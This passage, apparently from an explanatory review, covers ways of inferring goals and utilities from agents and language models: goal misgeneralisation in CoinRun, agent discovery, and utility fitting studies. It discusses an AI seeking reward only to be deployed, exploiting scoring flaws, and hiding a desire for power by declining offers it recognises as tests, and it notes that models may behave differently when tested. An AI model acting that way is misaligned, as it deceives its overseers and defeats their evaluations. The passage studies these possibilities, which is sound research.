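In the second experiment, the researchers used optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and down the last column.

| Goal squares | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
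|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the known reward falls by more than half, although it rises slightly at the last step. As with the mouse and the four rooms, more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for an unknown utility hardly changes, because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that policy's route more precisely than the true reward does.

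The first row also shows that the network's result is only a lower bound. The true reward is a utility function over states and scores 37.8, but the best one the network found scores about 34.3.

The experiment illustrates another objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that behaviour may not show whether an agent has a goal or a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by some margin. The agent with four goal squares values them all equally, but the best-fitting utility function values only the near ones. To tell the difference, an observer would have to block the near squares and see whether the agent goes to the others.

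### What a low or high score can miss

Besides choosing too broad a target, an observer can overlook one. If a system strongly pursues something she doesn't measure, MEG may be misleadingly low. The maximum score also depends on the level of detail, such as whether she records a choice between two options or twenty. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a lack of evidence doesn't show that the system has no goal.

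MEG also covers only the situations that the system actually gets into. Suppose two mice have identical policies except at the first fork in a maze, where one goes left and the other goes right. The left branch leads to cheese through 50 more forks, each with one correct turn, which both mice would take every time. The right branch leads to an empty room, where both would wander at random. The first mouse makes 51 perfect choices and scores about 35 for the goal of reaching the cheese, while the second scores at most 0.69, though it would have navigated the other 50 forks just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

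MEG is also harder to apply when there are other agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds a second mouse that wants the same cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer could treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and calculate MEG for the first, but the score would apply only as long as the second mouse didn't adapt. Game-theoretic models that let both mice adapt soon become too large to solve.

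### Applications to language models

Another problem with judging goals by performance is that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt, one of the inventors of MEG, and his colleagues instead define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. They measure those capabilities on subtasks, calculate how well the model could do on the whole task, and compare this with how well it does. A model that can average many noisy measurements but averages only two scores low. Making one random move in every ten would lower a model's MEG, but the model can still score high on this measure if it can't do any better.

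In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. They compared its moves with optimal ones but did not calculate MEG. The model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

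They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key, now useless, in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than without a key.

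An observer who used only the goal square as the target could not have predicted this preference, since both paths reach it equally well. If the agent would otherwise take each path half the time, taking one of them 67.3% of the time adds only about 0.06 to the MEG for a target that includes the key. Distinguishing such a weak preference from chance would take many runs.

Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations. The classifiers recovered a coarse map of the grid, including roughly where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. An observer can then judge a move by this map instead of the actual grid, so a model that heads efficiently for the wrong square doesn't look aimless. MacDermott and colleagues had proposed including such internal evidence in MEG by using utility functions that depend on a network's hidden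 states.

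## Testing a goal hypothesis by changing the environment

To tell apart two goals that both fit a system's behaviour so far, an observer has to find a situation where the goals would lead to different actions and see what the system does. The best-known experiment of this kind used a simple video game.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

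Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount in every training level. They compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, which misleads the observer in inverse reinforcement learning but here misdirects the training.

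Moving the coin changes the agent's input, since the agent plays from the image on the screen. The test is weaker than it looks, because a character that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and that agent also ran past coins without seeking them out. Only levels where the coin lies off the route to the end can show whether an agent's goal is to get the coin or to reach the end.

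The agent's goal might also be "go to the wall" rather than "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues changed the environment so that the character could walk through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, so "go right" fits better. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic therefore fits "go to the wall" even though the agent's actions fit "go right", and neither goal is the coin.

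Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half. Arghal and colleagues suggest that their language model made detours to a useless key for a similar reason, since keys usually mean progress in games.

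Failure in a new environment doesn't always reveal a goal. A mouse that has memorised one route may get lost if it starts somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues therefore use the comparison from *Agents and Devices*, and call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and an agent with some goal explains the path better than a device does. They tested this in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 for a policy that got lost.

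### Changing the training

Researchers have also varied the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents ignored the moved coin much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere. But when the cheese in a maze could appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

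In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. They compare the true goal with a proxy, such as "go to the corner". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing to degree C if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true reward by more than C.

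Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible reward may produce it. If 90% of the levels after training are distinguishing to degree 0.5, such a policy can lose more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it will happen. The experiment that placed coins at random in 2% of training levels suggests that a few distinguishing levels can do much to prevent it.

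Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels by looking for high regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most ε on average, whatever the mix of levels after training. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen and requires the reward to be correct in all of them. In grid experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

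An agent may also face choices between objects that it never had to compare in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes that each contained one object, such as a red cross. Some agents learned to reach one object, and others learned to reach one and then another. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair.

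They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent's probability of choosing one object over another depends on the difference between their scores, as in the noisy choice rule used earlier. After fitting the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, they predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could have failed this test, because no set of scores can fit all the preferences of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The training did not require the agents to be so consistent.

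In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour, so the feature an agent learns to pursue seems to depend on details of the set-up. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. The latest training goal is therefore not enough to predict an agent's choices. Brown and Young predicted choices better with a model that simulates how a few preference variables change over the whole training history.

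### Agents as systems that would adapt

In the permeable-wall experiment, the agent's moves had new effects but its behaviour stayed the same. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Under this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The ball on the tilted row isn't an agent either, although its MEG is perfect, because it would roll right whatever happened at the end.

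Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and steps left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it moves the way it steps, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, it therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

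The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism is p for the position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the step. The experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and records its new policy.

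| p | q | Chance of cheese after stepping right | Chance of cheese after stepping left | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

The experimenter should change one mechanism at a time. If she goes directly from the first row to the last, the best step stays the same, so she can't distinguish a mouse that adapts from one that always steps right.

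The discovery algorithm uses such experiments to find out which variable is a decision and which is the goal:

1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, vary one of these and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them. For the mouse, this gives arrows from p and q to the policy.
2. For each of these arrows, check whether the mouse cares about the variable for its own sake, by cutting the variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse has the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it stops responding to the ice. Its position was therefore only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to q.
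3. Check that the mouse responds because its step matters. If the ice sends it left or right at random whatever it does, it should stop responding to q as well.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable it starts from as a utility and the variable it points to as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. The main ones are that the agent makes the best choice after every change and breaks ties consistently, and that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely. The method will therefore miss the goal of a mouse that hasn't noticed the moving floor.

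The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its utility, so a means again looks like an end.

The method can also reveal goals that an ordinary causal diagram does not show. Suppose a content recommender tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of each user, rather than actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to influence people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues argue that if the developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to what they see would change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

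### What counts as letting a system adapt

The recommender adapts only if its developers refit the user model and retrain it. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same issue using a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between a reinforcement learning process, which would produce a different policy in a different environment, and the trained policy, which generally stays the same.

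Whether the CoinRun agent passes this test depends on whether we retrain it after changing the environment. Training with coins in varied places produces an agent that seeks them, so the training process adapts to where the coin is. But an agent already trained with the coin at the end of the level doesn't adapt when we move the coin. To predict what that agent will do, we need to test it without retraining it.

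A trained policy can still adapt if information about the change reaches it as input. For example, a robot mouse that remembers its last few steps could detect that stepping left on the moving floor takes it right, and start stepping the other way without further training. A person can adapt after being told about the change in one sentence.

### What an observer can predict without a new test

Sometimes nobody can test a system in the new environment before people rely on it there. Bellot and colleagues calculate what we can still infer from its past behaviour. They assume that the system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its world model, and that the observer can see how much utility each decision produced.

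The AI is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the results of each decision match what would happen there. In a new environment, the AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

In the earlier medical example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Of every five patients in training, two already had that blood pressure. One of those two does well on A, and both do well on B. Of the other three, one does well on A and one on B. The AI is grounded, so it knows these figures.

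But nobody has observed how those three patients would respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure. All of them might do well, or none. Treatment A could therefore work for one to four patients in five, and B for two to five.

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the AI's expected utility for one treatment minus its expected utility for the other. The lowest possible gap in favour of B is 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4, and the lowest possible gap in favour of A is 1/5 − 5/5 = −0.8. Because both are negative, the observer can't tell which treatment the AI prefers, even though the AI knows its training environment perfectly and always makes the best choice.

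To rule out A, the observer needs B's worst case to be better than A's best case. If z is the blood pressure that the drug produces, the condition is

P_B(z and good outcome) > P_A(z and good outcome) + 1 − P_A(z),

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities seen in training under each treatment. In the example, this would require 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6. If four-fifths of the training patients had already had blood pressure z, with the same success rates among them, the two sides would be 0.8 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and she could rule out A.

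With these success rates, more than two-thirds of the patients must already have blood pressure z. Even if B always worked at that blood pressure and A never did, more than half would still need to have it. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide mainly to situations that were already common. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. If it fails, two world models fit all the data but imply that different treatments are better.

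An AI that also sees other information about each patient is harder to predict. The drug might change that information too, so patients whose response nobody has observed could end up in any group.

The table shows how the lowest possible gaps change under other assumptions.

| Situation | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the AI is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
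| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No drug, but 90% of the new patients have that blood pressure instead of 40% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the fourth row are for patients with that blood pressure, and the true limits may be less extreme. In the last row, past behaviour provides no information. The same is true if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the utility she can see.

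If the AI ignores differences in utility below a small margin, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than that margin. She can rule out more decisions by observing a grounded AI in several environments, or by using knowledge of what causes what. But an AI's behaviour can never reveal some of its beliefs, such as whether a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group, which is one definition of a fair decision.

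### Choosing a change that separates the goals

A test is certain to distinguish between two goals only if no behaviour is best for both. The table applies this condition to the three explanations of the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

| Test | "Get the coin" | "Go right" | "Go to the end wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New level with the coin at the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
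| Coin on the way to the end | Takes the coin | Takes it in passing | Takes it in passing |
| Coin off the route | Makes a detour | Ignores the coin | Ignores the coin |
| Coin off the route and a permeable wall | Makes a detour | Walks through the wall | Stops at the wall |

Testing the agent on a thousand new levels of the first kind would show that it is competent, but not which goal it has. One level of the last kind distinguishes all three, if the agent doesn't make a mistake. Other explanations may remain. For example, "move away from the start" and "go right" predict the same behaviour unless the character starts in the middle of a level with open ground on both sides. As with the mouse that hates cheese, no change of environment can rule out the possibility that the agent hates the coin.

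Goal hypotheses that predict the same behaviour are harder to tell apart if the system can recognise a test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the December 2025 post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describes three kinds of motivation that training could favour. An AI may want a high reward, or want to be the version its developers keep. It may want long-term power, and seek a high reward only so that its developers will deploy it. Or it may have a collection of narrower habits and aims that happened to do well in training. All three could produce the same behaviour during training, including exploiting flaws in how the developers score the AI's work, but they would lead to very different behaviour after deployment.

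The follow-up argues that an AI with only narrow aims is unlikely to be good at pursuing strategies unlike any it used in training. Offering an unfamiliar way to get a high score might therefore distinguish it from an AI that wants reward. But an AI that wants power would also go for the high score if it thought it was still in training. To distinguish the AI that wants power from the one that wants reward, the experimenter could offer a chance to gain power at the cost of a lower score. If the AI that wants power realises this is a test, it may turn the offer down, as an AI that only wants reward would.

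## Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers have fitted utility functions to language models on a scale that would be hard to match with human subjects. They can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation so that no answer affects the next. Economists cannot ask a person that many questions or prevent earlier answers from affecting later ones.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

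For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They repeated every comparison with the options swapped and usually sent each prompt ten times.

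The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test, so the researchers chose pairs in rounds. After each round, they fitted utilities to the answers so far and mostly chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had rarely come up.

The fitted model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The language model behaves as if it drew a fresh utility for each option from a bell curve and picked the higher one, so that

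P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model picks x 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then tested how well the fitted utilities predicted choices they had not used for fitting. Predictions became steadily more accurate as the language models became larger. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were government policies, or lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries or animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type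 of outcome.

Larger models also had more transitive preferences. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, the chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) fell below 1% for the largest models.

### How hard these tests are to pass

A utility function would fit a model with no stable preferences poorly. Suppose a coin toss had fixed the model's answer for each pair. No utility function could then predict more than half of the held-out answers, and a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to a triple are cyclic.

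But a model can pass with quite crude preferences. Suppose it sorts outcomes into ten equally large grades, from dreadful to excellent, always picks the option with the better grade, and answers arbitrarily when the grades are the same. Two random outcomes share a grade about one time in ten, so the best prediction is right in

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

of cases. A cycle requires three outcomes with the same grade, so only about 1/100 × 1/4 = 0.25% of triples form one. Both figures are close to those for real models. They support the claim that a model ranks a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike, but say much less about its ranking of two similar outcomes.

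A model that always answers "A" would also be easy to fit. After averaging over both orders of the options, each of its choices becomes 50–50, which a constant utility function predicts exactly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measured how decisively models chose, and found that larger models were more decisive.

Their test of expected utility is harder to pass. They asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model maximises expected utility, the utility fitted to this lottery should lie halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The fitting method doesn't guarantee this, because it infers the gaps between utilities from how often the model's answers vary, while von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred them from lotteries. The average error was smaller in more capable models. The same was true for events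 without stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be an average over the possible candidates. These are trends across models, so they don't show that any one model maximises expected utility exactly.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. If the good ending has utility 1 and the bad one 0, a starting situation with a 70% chance of the good ending should have utility 0.7. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit became much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so a good fit is not automatic.

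A good fit still doesn't show that the utilities measure what a model wants. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two American cities had more people. One ranking was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, but this doesn't show that these models want cities to be large. Similarly, a model's choices between outcomes could come from predicting what people would approve of.

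### Wording, order and the right to abstain

A forced choice makes a model pick one option even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues report that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no consistent preference it usually answered "B", while GPT-4o usually answered "A". They interpret this as a way to express indifference. When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging answers over both orders improved predictions of held-out choices across many models.

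This reply works less well for a model whose answers depend only on position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features such as a view. It found that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, Llama 3.3 70B favoured it less strongly, and GPT-4o showed little or no such bias.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged the most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

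Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they regard the pattern of forced choices as more revealing. A neutral answer could be something the model has learned to say about sensitive topics. But the forced choices could also come from a slight leaning that would not affect the model's answer if it could abstain. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. One could test these explanations by asking a model to choose between saving nine American lives and saving one Japanese life, with a neutral option. A model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the Japanese life, while a model that values all lives equally would save the nine Americans.

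The exchange rate also makes a small difference in utility look large. Mazeika and colleagues assume that saving N lives in a country has utility a ln(N) + b. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a).

A rate of ten therefore means that the difference between the countries is 2.3a, the same as the utility gained when the number of lives saved rises tenfold. If the model's choices depend little on the number of lives saved, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate.

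How much wording matters depends on what is being measured. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and relabelled the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Changing the order of the response options, or asking for a number instead of the text of the answer, often moved the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the differences between countries. The two results are compatible because small changes in the utility of each outcome will barely alter a ranking that runs from an asteroid strike to half a million dollars, but changes of that size can reverse a comparison between two countries.

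### One ranking or several

The random utility model treats every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, using jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and they asked about every pair in both orders, with four wordings.

If the noise is the same for every item, a model that picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained significant in tests of one wording and one order at a time.

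This doesn't necessarily refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and x has a standard deviation of 10 while the others have 0.1. The model then predicts that y is chosen over z almost always, but x over z only 58% of the time. It can't account for a cycle in which each option wins more than half of its comparisons with the next, because it requires the option with the higher average utility to win more often. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

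One paper proposes that a language model may have several rankings, each consistent in itself, and answer from one of them at random. It compares this mixture with a single noisy ranking by fitting both to the language model's choices between some pairs of items and predicting its choices between the other pairs. The mixture predicted as well or better in most cases. It helped most with moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and populations. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for the jokes.

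A mixture of rankings can fit more behaviour than a single ranking, but it can't fit everything. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so under a mixture the probabilities of those choices can't add up to more than 2. No mixture could fit a model that made each choice 80% of the time, because its probabilities would add up to 2.4.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns as several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. In simulations, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so its estimate of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas is uncertain.

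The factual tasks show that a model can produce several different rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like inconsistent information about Denver than a difference in values.

### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that inconsistency is built into language models. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then either outputs the most likely word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. He argues that choosing the most likely description of an action is structurally different from choosing the action with the highest expected value.

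Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 when asked about B and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are consistent, but if the model always gives its most likely answer, it will contradict itself by denying A, denying B and affirming "A or B".

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model's answers reflect three equally likely rankings of fruit:

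- apple, banana, cherry
- banana, cherry, apple
- cherry, apple, banana.

Apple beats banana in two of the three rankings, banana beats cherry in two, and cherry beats apple in two. A model that gives the most likely answer to each question therefore has cyclic preferences, as would a committee whose members held these rankings and voted on each pair.

The first of Goldstein's two main assumptions is that an ideally rational model's word probabilities reflect the meaning of the words, so that "yes" to "is A true?" is as likely as "no" to "is A not true?". Real models sometimes violate this. Goldstein accepts that for anyone who rejects the assumption, his result becomes the conditional claim that a model can have consistent outputs only if its word probabilities are not consistent in this sense.

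The second assumption, that the model is uncertain about claims of preference, is more doubtful. If the first fruit ranking has a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the most likely answers form no cycle, and answers drawn at random in separate conversations form one only about 2% of the time. If the model were certain of one ranking, there would be no cycles. A next-word predictor could also calculate which action has the highest expected utility and give a probability of 1 to the word that names it. Its choices would then be those of an expected-utility maximiser.

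Goldstein also notes that his results mainly concern questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and keep to them, so he suggests that an agent might exist for the length of a conversation even if the underlying model isn't one. The experiments give little support to a claim of strict impossibility. They show cycles in many models, but the rate is below 1% in the largest models, as one would expect from fairly confident answers with some randomness.

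### Budgets and prices

Economists' budget tests require a model to respond to prices, not just rank options. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which a model makes 25 choices like those of the Dutch households, dividing 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In another version, the model divides the points between itself and a stranger.

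*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests of this kind, with choices about risk, time, other people and food. GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people did in a parallel experiment. It averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's efficiency index in all four areas, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which also notes that the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. The scores hardly changed when the researchers told GPT to answer as someone of a different age or gender, but they did change with how the prompt described the choice.

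As in the experiments with people, simple rules can achieve such high scores. A model that always puts half its points in each account gets a perfect 1, because it maximises ln(x₁) + ln(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the payments from the two accounts. A model that always puts all its points in the account with the better rate also gets 1, because it maximises x₁ + x₂. Neither rule requires the model to weigh up risk.

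Later results are more mixed. *Revealed Rationality* reports a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning models a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices considerably less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also raises the problem that a language model has no real budget, so the experimenter must treat part of a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

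Assigning a model a role can also replace one utility function with another. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to act as a student seeking the most budget-friendly choice, price alone predicted every answer. Utilities fitted to such answers describe the model together with its instructions.

Some developers ask language models to estimate what a user would pay for things, then fit a utility function to the estimates. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether these estimates are consistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay £10 to exchange the second for the first. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. These are estimates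 of a person's preferences, so they don't show whether the model has consistent preferences of its own.

### From stated choices to actual work

Most of these questions are hypothetical, and the model never receives the kayak or the money. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to ordinary behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though these answers are still stated choices rather than actions.

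Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcomes that models choose also motivate them. They had their seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models that had not seen the offer then judged which entry was better.

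The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would detect the difference.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model ranks high | Offers an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
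| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no clear difference in any of the 28 model-task combinations, but urging the model to make an effort helped in 25.

The models were not already doing their best, since urging them improved their work. This answers the objection that an expected-utility maximiser would do its best for either outcome because saving a few lives is still better than saving none. If effort lowers a model's utility, a better prize should make more effort worthwhile. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but then they had even less reason to believe the original questions. They also didn't ignore the offers, because harmful outcomes made their work worse. The simplest reading is that the fitted utilities predict answers to one kind of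 question but not how hard a model works. They may still predict other things. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused.

A model that recognises tests may also behave differently in them than after deployment, and utilities fitted to its test answers would then describe only its behaviour in tests. Mazeika and colleagues placed some of their questions after long passages of software work, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. But the models still had to answer "A" or "B", and the questions still looked like a questionnaire.

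### Effort towards a given goal

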